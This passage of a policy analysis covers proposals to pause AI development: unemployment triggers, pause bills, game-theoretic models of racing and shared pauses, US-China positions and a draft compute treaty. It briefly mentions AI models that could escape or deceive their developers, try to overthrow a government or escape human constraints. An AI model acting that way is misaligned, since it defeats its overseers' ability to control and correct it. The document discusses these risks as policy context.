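*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses US payroll records through September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for how each firm was doing. Employment of experienced workers was stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting people, and leaving out technology firms did not change the result. Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a French report on the Stanford research, puts the gap at 19% and attributes it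 mainly to less hiring rather than more layoffs.

The pattern is similar in Germany. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the ifo Institute, an economic research center, found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell from about 279,000 to 239,000 after the third quarter of 2022. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. Even if AI caused the whole fall among young workers, the about 40,000 lost jobs would be less than 0.1% of Germany's labor force.

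Other researchers have looked for such an effect and not found it:

- **United States.** Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two points to the rate, but still revealed no significant increase.
- **European Union.** Eurofound, an EU agency, found that hiring slowed after 2022 for both younger and older workers. The share of newly hired young people who entered occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025, Infobae reports.
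- **Canada.** Youth hiring fell further in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI might replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

These findings may be compatible with the Stanford study. Young people who can't get work as programmers may take other jobs, which would reduce employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. That change could leave many graduates in worse careers, but it wouldn't set off a pause tied to the unemployment rate.

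Employers rarely blame AI for job cuts. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those using AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian-language report. Of the employers that had cut staff, 9% gave AI as the main reason, so about 1% of employers using AI had cut jobs mainly because of it.

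In July, Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, similarly saw no significant effect on the US labor market yet, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei had warned in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment is still far below that range, but the forecast runs to 2030, so the present figures don't refute it.

### Whether AI must be the cause

A rule to pause AI whenever unemployment is high, whatever the cause, would be simple, but an ordinary recession could then start a pause that did nothing for the people out of work. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI has increased hiring in factories and construction. A pause could make unemployment worse by ending some of those jobs during a recession.

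Requiring proof that AI was responsible would avoid this but would lead to long disputes. Tahsin Mehdi, who worked on the Canadian study, said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those of tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic. Investigators would have to estimate how many people would have had jobs without AI.

Better records of AI's effect on jobs would help. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). But a company could blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer beginners, layoff reports would also miss most of its effect.

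Supporters of the trigger can reply that the cause will be clearer by the time unemployment is high enough to matter. Anthropic's researchers point out that nobody needed advanced statistics to explain the jump in unemployment in early 2020. If unemployment reached 20% while companies' output and profits were growing, AI would be the likely cause. A law could use that combination as its test, or presume that AI was responsible unless developers showed otherwise.

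### Whether the pause would come too late

Unemployment rises long after a model becomes able to do a job. Employers must first buy the model, reorganize the work and decide to lay people off or not replace those who leave.

Unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the 22 months from December 2007 to October 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s. At that speed, unemployment would take almost six years to rise from 4% to 20%. Amodei writes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A country that waited for 20% unemployment before pausing could therefore let AI advance far beyond the models that began to replace workers.

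A lower threshold would start the pause sooner, but a threshold of 10% unemployment would have triggered one in 1982 and 2009, when AI was not the cause. A reasonable compromise would be to require evidence of AI's role at 10% but not at 20%.

Even a prompt pause might not stop the job losses, because companies could keep using the models they already had. Suppose existing models could replace 30 million workers but employers had replaced only 10 million. A halt to training would protect people whose jobs only future models could do, but it would not protect the 20 million workers whom existing models could still replace. Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June that includes plans for unemployment above any historical peak. Anthropic based its recommendations on the spread of AI capabilities that already exist or will arrive within about a year.

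The obvious remedy is to limit deployment too. Anthropic would support some form of this at around 10% unemployment, through government rules and incentives "that manage the pace of displacement". It wants them to apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes similar "brakes", such as rules that keep a person involved in certain decisions. These would limit how far firms could replace workers, while letting the use of AI expand.

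Limits on deployment would address the harm more directly than a halt to training, but they would be harder to enforce. A regulator can tell when a hospital replaces its clerks with an AI system, but it can't easily tell that a new company would have hired 50 clerks if AI had not existed. Foreign competitors without such limits could also offer the same service for less. And unless training stopped as well, developers would keep building models that could replace more people, which would increase the pressure to lift the limits.

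A pause triggered by unemployment also needs a condition for ending. If the pause ended whenever the rate fell back to 19%, training could stop and start with each change in the rate. If it lasted until unemployment returned to 5%, it might never end, because stopping new models would not by itself create jobs.

### Bills that use an unemployment figure

No known bill or party proposal would halt AI development when unemployment or any other labor-market figure reached a set level. Several proposals use such a figure for other purposes.

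Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start an automatic response across the government if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported. Regulators and grant programs would have to prioritize employment. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, CBS News reports.

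Representative Greg Casar, who also cosponsors the bill to ban superintelligence, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in fields such as housing and child care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The tax would start at 2% of the value of the tokens (small units of text) that a company's models process or 3% of its AI sales, whichever was greater. Both percentages would rise once unemployment passed 5%, by a measure that also counts people who have given up looking because they believe there are no jobs, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

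The table compares these thresholds with the poll's. The last column assumes that the labor force stays at its November 2026 size.

| Proposal | Threshold | What would follow | More people out of work than in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's AI tax | 5%, broader rate | A higher tax on AI companies | 1.3 million |
| Schatz's planned bill | 5.5% for two quarters | Priority for jobs across the government | 2.5 million |
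| Wyden's bill | 8.5% | Unemployment benefits for a year | 7.6 million |
| Anthropic's framework | About 10% | More income support and retraining; rules on the pace of displacement | 10 million |
| The forum polls | 20% | A pause | 27 million |

Casar has argued that a tax would "slow down job loss" as well as pay for new jobs. At the starting rates, it would slow job loss only a little, because an employer that can use AI to do work for a tenth of a worker's salary will still do so with a 3% tax.

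Bills that would restrict AI development don't use unemployment as a trigger. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI immediately.

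Another bill by Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, comes closest to making a pause depend on jobs. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that, among other things, put policies in place "to prevent job displacement". Unemployment would not trigger the moratorium, and the bill sets no unemployment figure. Developers could still train models in their existing data centers.

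### Helping workers directly

Many economists and politicians would rather help people who lose their jobs than stop the technology. In his June essay, Amodei recommends better statistics, wage insurance (which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job), tax incentives for employers to keep staff, and training. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would add long-term support such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on companies or capital gains. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that accelerates those risks, and not for job loss.

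Policies such as wage insurance and retraining have a clear advantage over a pause because they can help workers already replaced by existing models, and they let everyone keep the benefits of better AI, including the growth that would help pay for these policies. Their results vary, however. Anthropic's framework cites US evidence that wage insurance increases employment and pays for itself, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short programs tied to particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

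The safety net is also unprepared for a sudden shock. Many states' unemployment insurance systems run on old software that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with known increases in unemployment, which suggests that the system is missing people who need it. Supporters of a pause can argue that it would give governments time to repair the system. Opponents can reply that governments can begin now without knowing how many jobs AI will eliminate, as Evermore (2026) urges in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*.

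Money also can't replace everything people get from work. Amodei considers meaning and purpose ultimately more important than income, and thinks policy can help mainly by giving society time to work out where people will find them. A supporter of this trigger could argue that a pause would also provide that time. Amodei would provide it by slowing layoffs, which gives up less than a pause if AI's other benefits are large, but works only if employers respond to the incentives.

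### Jobs and loss of control

People who mainly fear losing control of AI have little reason to choose this trigger, because that danger doesn't depend on how many people have jobs. Unemployment of 20% would require employers across the economy to adopt AI, but a dangerous model could escape or deceive its developer while only that company was using it and official unemployment was still at 4%. Driverless trucks and automated call centers could also put millions out of work without bringing anyone closer to losing control. The unemployment trigger would be at best a fallback for someone like Søren Elverlin, an EA Forum voter whose only stated reason for slowing AI down was "Otherwise I expect AI will kill us".

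Arepo, the EA Forum voter who was sympathetic to a pause after mass unemployment, wrote in the comments on Denkenberger's poll that effective altruists greatly overstate the case for expecting extinction and understate AI's potential benefits, and that regulation could backfire in many ways. Someone who thinks this has good reason to let development continue until serious harm appears. Unemployment suits them as a trigger for a pause because, unlike extinction, it leaves governments able to compensate people afterward.

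## Pausing alone and pausing together

Now or after a trigger, every company and country has to decide whether to pause before its rivals do. Pausing alone may achieve little if the others carry on and catch up. But if everyone waits for someone else to go first, nobody pauses, even if they would all like to.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this problem. In both models, countries A and B each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the tables shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

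In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other pauses.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A by one point in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Trust doesn't solve this, because a country still gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will pause. The two need an agreement under which a country that cheats loses more than the point it gains.

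In an assurance game, each country likes a shared pause best.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If *q* is the chance that B pauses, A can expect 4*q* from pausing and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from racing, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half. For example, pausing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4 if *q* is 70%, but pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6 if *q* is 30%. Two countries that both want a pause can therefore end up racing because each doubts the other, and good evidence of each other's intentions may be enough to prevent this.

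Axios described the competition among AI labs as a classic prisoner's dilemma. But the heads of several labs say they would slow down if everyone else did, which would make it closer to an assurance game.

### Which beliefs lead to which game

The main difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game is whether a country would rather race alone or join a shared pause, which depends on how risky it thinks racing is. Suppose a government values winning the race safely at 100, a shared pause at 80 and an AI catastrophe at 0. If it puts the risk of catastrophe from racing alone at 10%, racing alone is worth 90, more than a shared pause, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the risk at 30%, racing alone is worth only 70, so it is in an assurance game. At 20%, the two options are worth the same.

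Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A government that accepted that estimate could still prefer to race alone if it valued victory this highly. If it valued a shared pause at 95, it would prefer the pause at any risk above 5%.

Beliefs about losing the race matter too. In the assurance game, the chance of a rival pausing has to exceed

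(*d* − *c*) / ((*d* − *c*) + (*a* − *b*)),

where *a* is the value of both pausing, *b* of racing alone, *c* of pausing alone and *d* of both racing. With the numbers in the table, this is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster might lower *c* from 0 to −3, which raises the required chance to 80%. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would be equally bad whoever built it might raise *c* to 0.75, which lowers the required chance to 20%.

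Supporters of a unilateral pause can go further and argue that pausing alone may be better than both countries racing, if one country's pause makes a catastrophe less likely even while the other races. A country that believes pausing alone is better, and also prefers a shared pause to racing alone, should pause whatever its rival does. Much of the dispute about acting alone is therefore about whether one country's pause reduces the risk of catastrophe if the other keeps racing.

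### How long a lead lasts

A country that wants to stay ahead can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose it is six months ahead. If its rival advances as fast as the leader did before the pause, the lead lasts six months. If the rival slows to half that speed because it had been copying the leader, the lead lasts 12 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*r* months, where *r* is the rival's speed divided by the leader's speed before the pause.

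Followers copy leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and training on their models' outputs. But it is probably too hopeful to assume that a rival would move at half speed while catching up, because the leader's existing models would stay on sale and the rival could keep learning from them until it drew level. It would lack a leader to copy only once it tried to pull ahead.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months. The table shows how many months each of those leads would last.

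| Rival's speed, compared with the leader's before the pause | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Equally fast | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| One and a half times as fast | 2.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 |

OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used up about 7% of a seven-month lead. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would use up most of that lead.

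Epoch's figures may understate the American lead, because they compare released models and Anthropic has a more capable one in internal use. AI may also be speeding up research more in the United States than in China. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so a rival still moving at the old speed would need a year to match six months of Anthropic's progress. That advantage would shrink once the rival's own models began to speed up its research.

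A company that pauses alone has less time before rivals catch up than its country does. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* compared models' scores on a capabilities index in spring 2026 and guessed that labs they distrusted, such as Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader. The commenter concluded that a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI.

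### Reasons to pause first

A government can order its own companies to stop without waiting for other countries to agree. This is one reason PauseAI wants individual countries to pause right away. Some experts think there is little time. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing center, thinks AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says AI development should probably slow down now, until people have the security and governance to slow it more sharply later.

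An American pause would also delay the most capable systems even if China ignored it. The frontier would not advance until a Chinese developer reached it, which would take seven months if the American lead were its average length and China progressed as fast as the leader had. Every later advance would then come about seven months late. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how well people use the time and how much worse it would be for China to lead.

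Pausing first could also show good faith. Calls in America for a slowdown have struck people in China as an attempt to preserve the US lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). An actual pause would reduce that lead, so China would find it harder to dismiss. In an assurance game, pausing first could convince China that the United States is more likely than not to keep its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would only give China a chance to gain ground.

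When one nuclear power has held back on its own, its rival has sometimes followed and sometimes not. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But Bush was giving up weapons of little remaining military use as the Cold War was ending, whereas the American and Chinese governments both want more frontier AI.

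### The Sanders and Casar bill

The leading proposal for a pause by one country is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Under the House bill, an advanced AI system is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the number every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose society-wide risks. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model. Read literally, the bill would prevent a company from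 fixing a safety flaw in a model already on sale by retraining it.

The pause would end once the government had a fully staffed department and written safety rules, even without evidence that anyone had learned to control more capable AI. The president would choose the department's leaders, and so would have a lot of influence over when the pause ends. An administration that disliked the pause could rush out weak rules, while slow hiring could prolong it for years. Major federal rules often take more than a year to write, so the pause could easily outlast a seven-month lead.

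Development could then resume under supervision. Companies would have to get a federal charter, give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, and get approval before releasing an advanced model, Scripps News reports. The department could also order a dangerous system taken off the internet, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

Sanders and Casar reworded the permanent ban on superintelligence before introducing their bill. In their first summary, on 3 September, the ban covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people might think existing models already do. The version they unveiled 20 days later covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

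The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would outlaw "AI building AI". Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so this ban could affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence, depending on how regulators interpreted it.

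People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modeled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make it safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

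The bill was still in committee in November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause to top the Democrats' agenda from the first day.

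Even so, the new majority could not pass the bill alone. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. President Trump has shown no sign of supporting the bill, and not all Democrats support it.

The bill would start the pause without a treaty, but it would also require the new department to work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev. The comparison fits the international part of the bill better than the pause. Reagan deployed new missiles in Europe from 1983 while negotiating, and gave them up in 1987 only because the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own.

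### Reasons not to pause alone

In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was in front. According to Fudan University, it proposed instead that leading labs slow down or pause together to gain time for alignment research. The argument is strongest for a company with close rivals. If Anthropic stopped and a competitor two months behind did not, the competitor would catch up in about two months and then advance the frontier, possibly with less care. A US pause would avoid this particular problem by stopping all American companies at once.

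The White House makes a similar argument about countries. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". On this view, the United States is on course to win, and a pause would let China win instead. But a large lead also supports a different policy, because it gives the United States time to spend on safety. A small lead would make a pause riskier, but it would also make a US win less certain.

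Amodei objected in his September essay on pacing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). He wanted the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Such restrictions could lengthen a unilateral pause by slowing China. If they kept China at half the leader's speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. The Sanders and Casar bill also mentions export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad.

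But export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese officials regard them as an attempt to hold China back, so a US pause would be a much weaker signal of good faith if the US kept restricting chip exports.

A pause would also be expensive at home. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. A global pause would hurt those shares too, but under a unilateral one, foreign companies might also take the lost business.

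### Agreements between companies

Companies that fear pausing alone could try to agree to pause together, but antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to stop improving their products could violate it. A good motive may not excuse the agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defense that competition itself was unsafe.

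Any company may legally pause on its own, but it is less clear that it may invite competitors to join. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for proposing on a call with investors that it and its only rival end their price war. A chief executive who publicly offers to pause if competitors do the same would have a much better reason, but no court has ruled on such an offer.

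A law that required every developer to pause would remove the antitrust risk, since companies are allowed to obey a law together. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules, perhaps with a government official present to make sure nobody discusses prices. Either way, companies need the government's help, which is one reason the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed it to the US government. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

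Some signatories are wary of the government's role, or of slowing down at all. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, would prefer labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

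### Promises to pause if others do

A promise to pause if others do is a middle way between pausing alone and waiting for a treaty. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. The next month, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. In September, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down.

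Such statements are easy to make if the speaker expects others to refuse. They would be stronger if they named the companies and countries that had to join and described what would count as pausing. If every party adopted Hassabis's condition and waited to see the others stop first, no one would pause. The usual solution is for everyone to sign an agreement in advance and stop on the same day.

**The researchers' pledge.** *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, applies this solution to individual employees, who would stop advancing AI only if enough colleagues at every frontier lab had promised to do the same. They could take leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify where each signatory works. Until the condition was met, it would keep signatories' names secret and publish only the number of signatures at each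 lab, without naming the lab.

The design removes the worst outcome in both games, since nobody stops work unless enough others do. Researchers who stop could still lose their jobs, and those on certain US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new employer. Chinese researchers might also face government scrutiny. A walkout will slow progress less as AI takes over more research.

The pledge is fragile because it requires every lab to take part. The proposal suggests seven labs, including two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each lab had an independent 80% chance of gathering enough signatures, there would be a 21% chance that all seven did. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise that chance to 33%, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

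Treaties have the same problem. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use. An AI agreement could take effect once countries with most of the world's AI computing power had joined, provided the others could not quickly catch up.

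**Keeping the promise.** In an assurance game, countries want to keep a reciprocal promise as long as they believe others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, they are tempted to break it, but repeating the game can give them a reason to keep it. Suppose two countries choose again every month, and each pauses until the other cheats, then races forever. If δ is the chance that the game continues for another month, keeping the promise is worth 3 a month, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth 4 in the first month and 1 a month after that, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when δ is one third or more.

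Reciprocal promises depend on each side expecting to be punished later if it cheats. Most disputes meet that condition easily, but AI may be an exception. If a month of secret AI development could produce a decisive advantage, a side that cheated would have no later punishment to fear. Reciprocal promises are therefore more reliable when each side can discover the other's cheating quickly, and when AI is still improving slowly enough for it to respond.

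### The US and Chinese governments

Neither government supports a pause. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage "superintelligence", his administration's new name for AI in general, and "not rein it in". He also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A week earlier he had written that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licenses for new models, though it includes some measures on national security risks.

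Judging by these statements, the United States is in the prisoner's dilemma, because Trump treats winning as the best outcome and has repeatedly dismissed the danger. Other American politicians see more to gain from cooperation. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

Chinese leaders take the risks more seriously in public, but have not offered to slow down. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should become more aware of the risks and keep AI safe and controllable. In September, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk, according to Zhang Yong's Chinese-language interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). But on 14 September, after Amodei's essay, foreign ministry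 spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI.

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (on the practical challenges of governing AI globally). Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

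The article does not call for a slowdown. It blames unnamed countries for imposing export controls, forming exclusive clubs outside the UN and destroying the trust that cooperation needs. It also complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models, while most developing countries have little part in AI. Readers who share that view would probably see a pause that froze the present distribution as unfair. Meanwhile, Chinese developers are pressing ahead. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports.

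The two governments have started to talk about narrower dangers. At their September summit, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, and that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway". After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

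Nicolas Miailhe, a cofounder of AI Safety Connect, told Zhang that other countries would have little reason to slow down alone if either the United States or China refused limits. He suggested that the two begin by monitoring and responding to AI incidents together, and then bring in other countries. This would build some trust, but a government sacrifices much less by sharing information about accidents than by giving up a chance to lead.

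Pausing together is also harder because China is behind, which the symmetrical tables don't show. A shared pause would keep the United States ahead, so it may be worth less to China than to the United States. Suppose the United States has the payoffs of the assurance game, but China values a shared pause at 2.5, below the 3 it would get from racing alone. China would then race whatever the United States did. Knowing this, the United States would race too, and both would get 1.

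Both would still prefer a shared pause, so a bargain is possible. If the United States offered something worth more than 0.5 to China, such as access to medical AI or a share in the benefits of existing models, China would also prefer a shared pause to racing alone. Relaxing the chip controls might be the concession China wants most, but it would also help China catch up faster if the agreement failed.

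## What a global pause now would contain

Even if the United States and China both wanted to pause, they would have to agree on what to stop, how to check that the other side had stopped, and when to start again. The most detailed text so far is a draft treaty of 15 articles from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of ways to enforce a compute limit.

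### Who would have to join

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assumes that superintelligence built anywhere with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe, so one country outside the agreement could defeat the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States and China alone would hold until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

Under their draft, the two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. Both countries would have to agree to every decision. A few other places matter because they make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, which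 claims it. But Taiwan already admits International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors to its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying.

Members would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, which would give those countries a reason to join.

### What it would forbid

The draft limits training by compute, with a separate limit for models that already exist.

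| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

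The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, and developers could still make modest changes to them, including safety fixes.

The draft also bans research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or weather modeling, could continue.

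One part of the draft is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not clear existing models could speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and mostly ignore how people used finished models. Claude now leads a substantial share of Anthropic's AI research, so an agreement signed today would also have to restrict the use of finished models for AI research.

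Checking whether people use models for AI research is much harder than checking whether they train them. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use by how chips exchange data, but a model answering a customer and a model designing an experiment look alike from outside. Developers could refuse requests for AI research and keep records for inspectors, but that would not work for models anyone can download. Scher and colleagues warned that checking how people use models might become impossible as the models improved.

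### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when it uses 16-bit numbers and runs at 40% of its maximum speed. The developer therefore needs about 32,000 H100s.

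That figure for the chip is out of date. Developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's maximum speed, and Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast as that. The last column of the table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the historical average that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, the same capability takes a ninth of the compute after two years.

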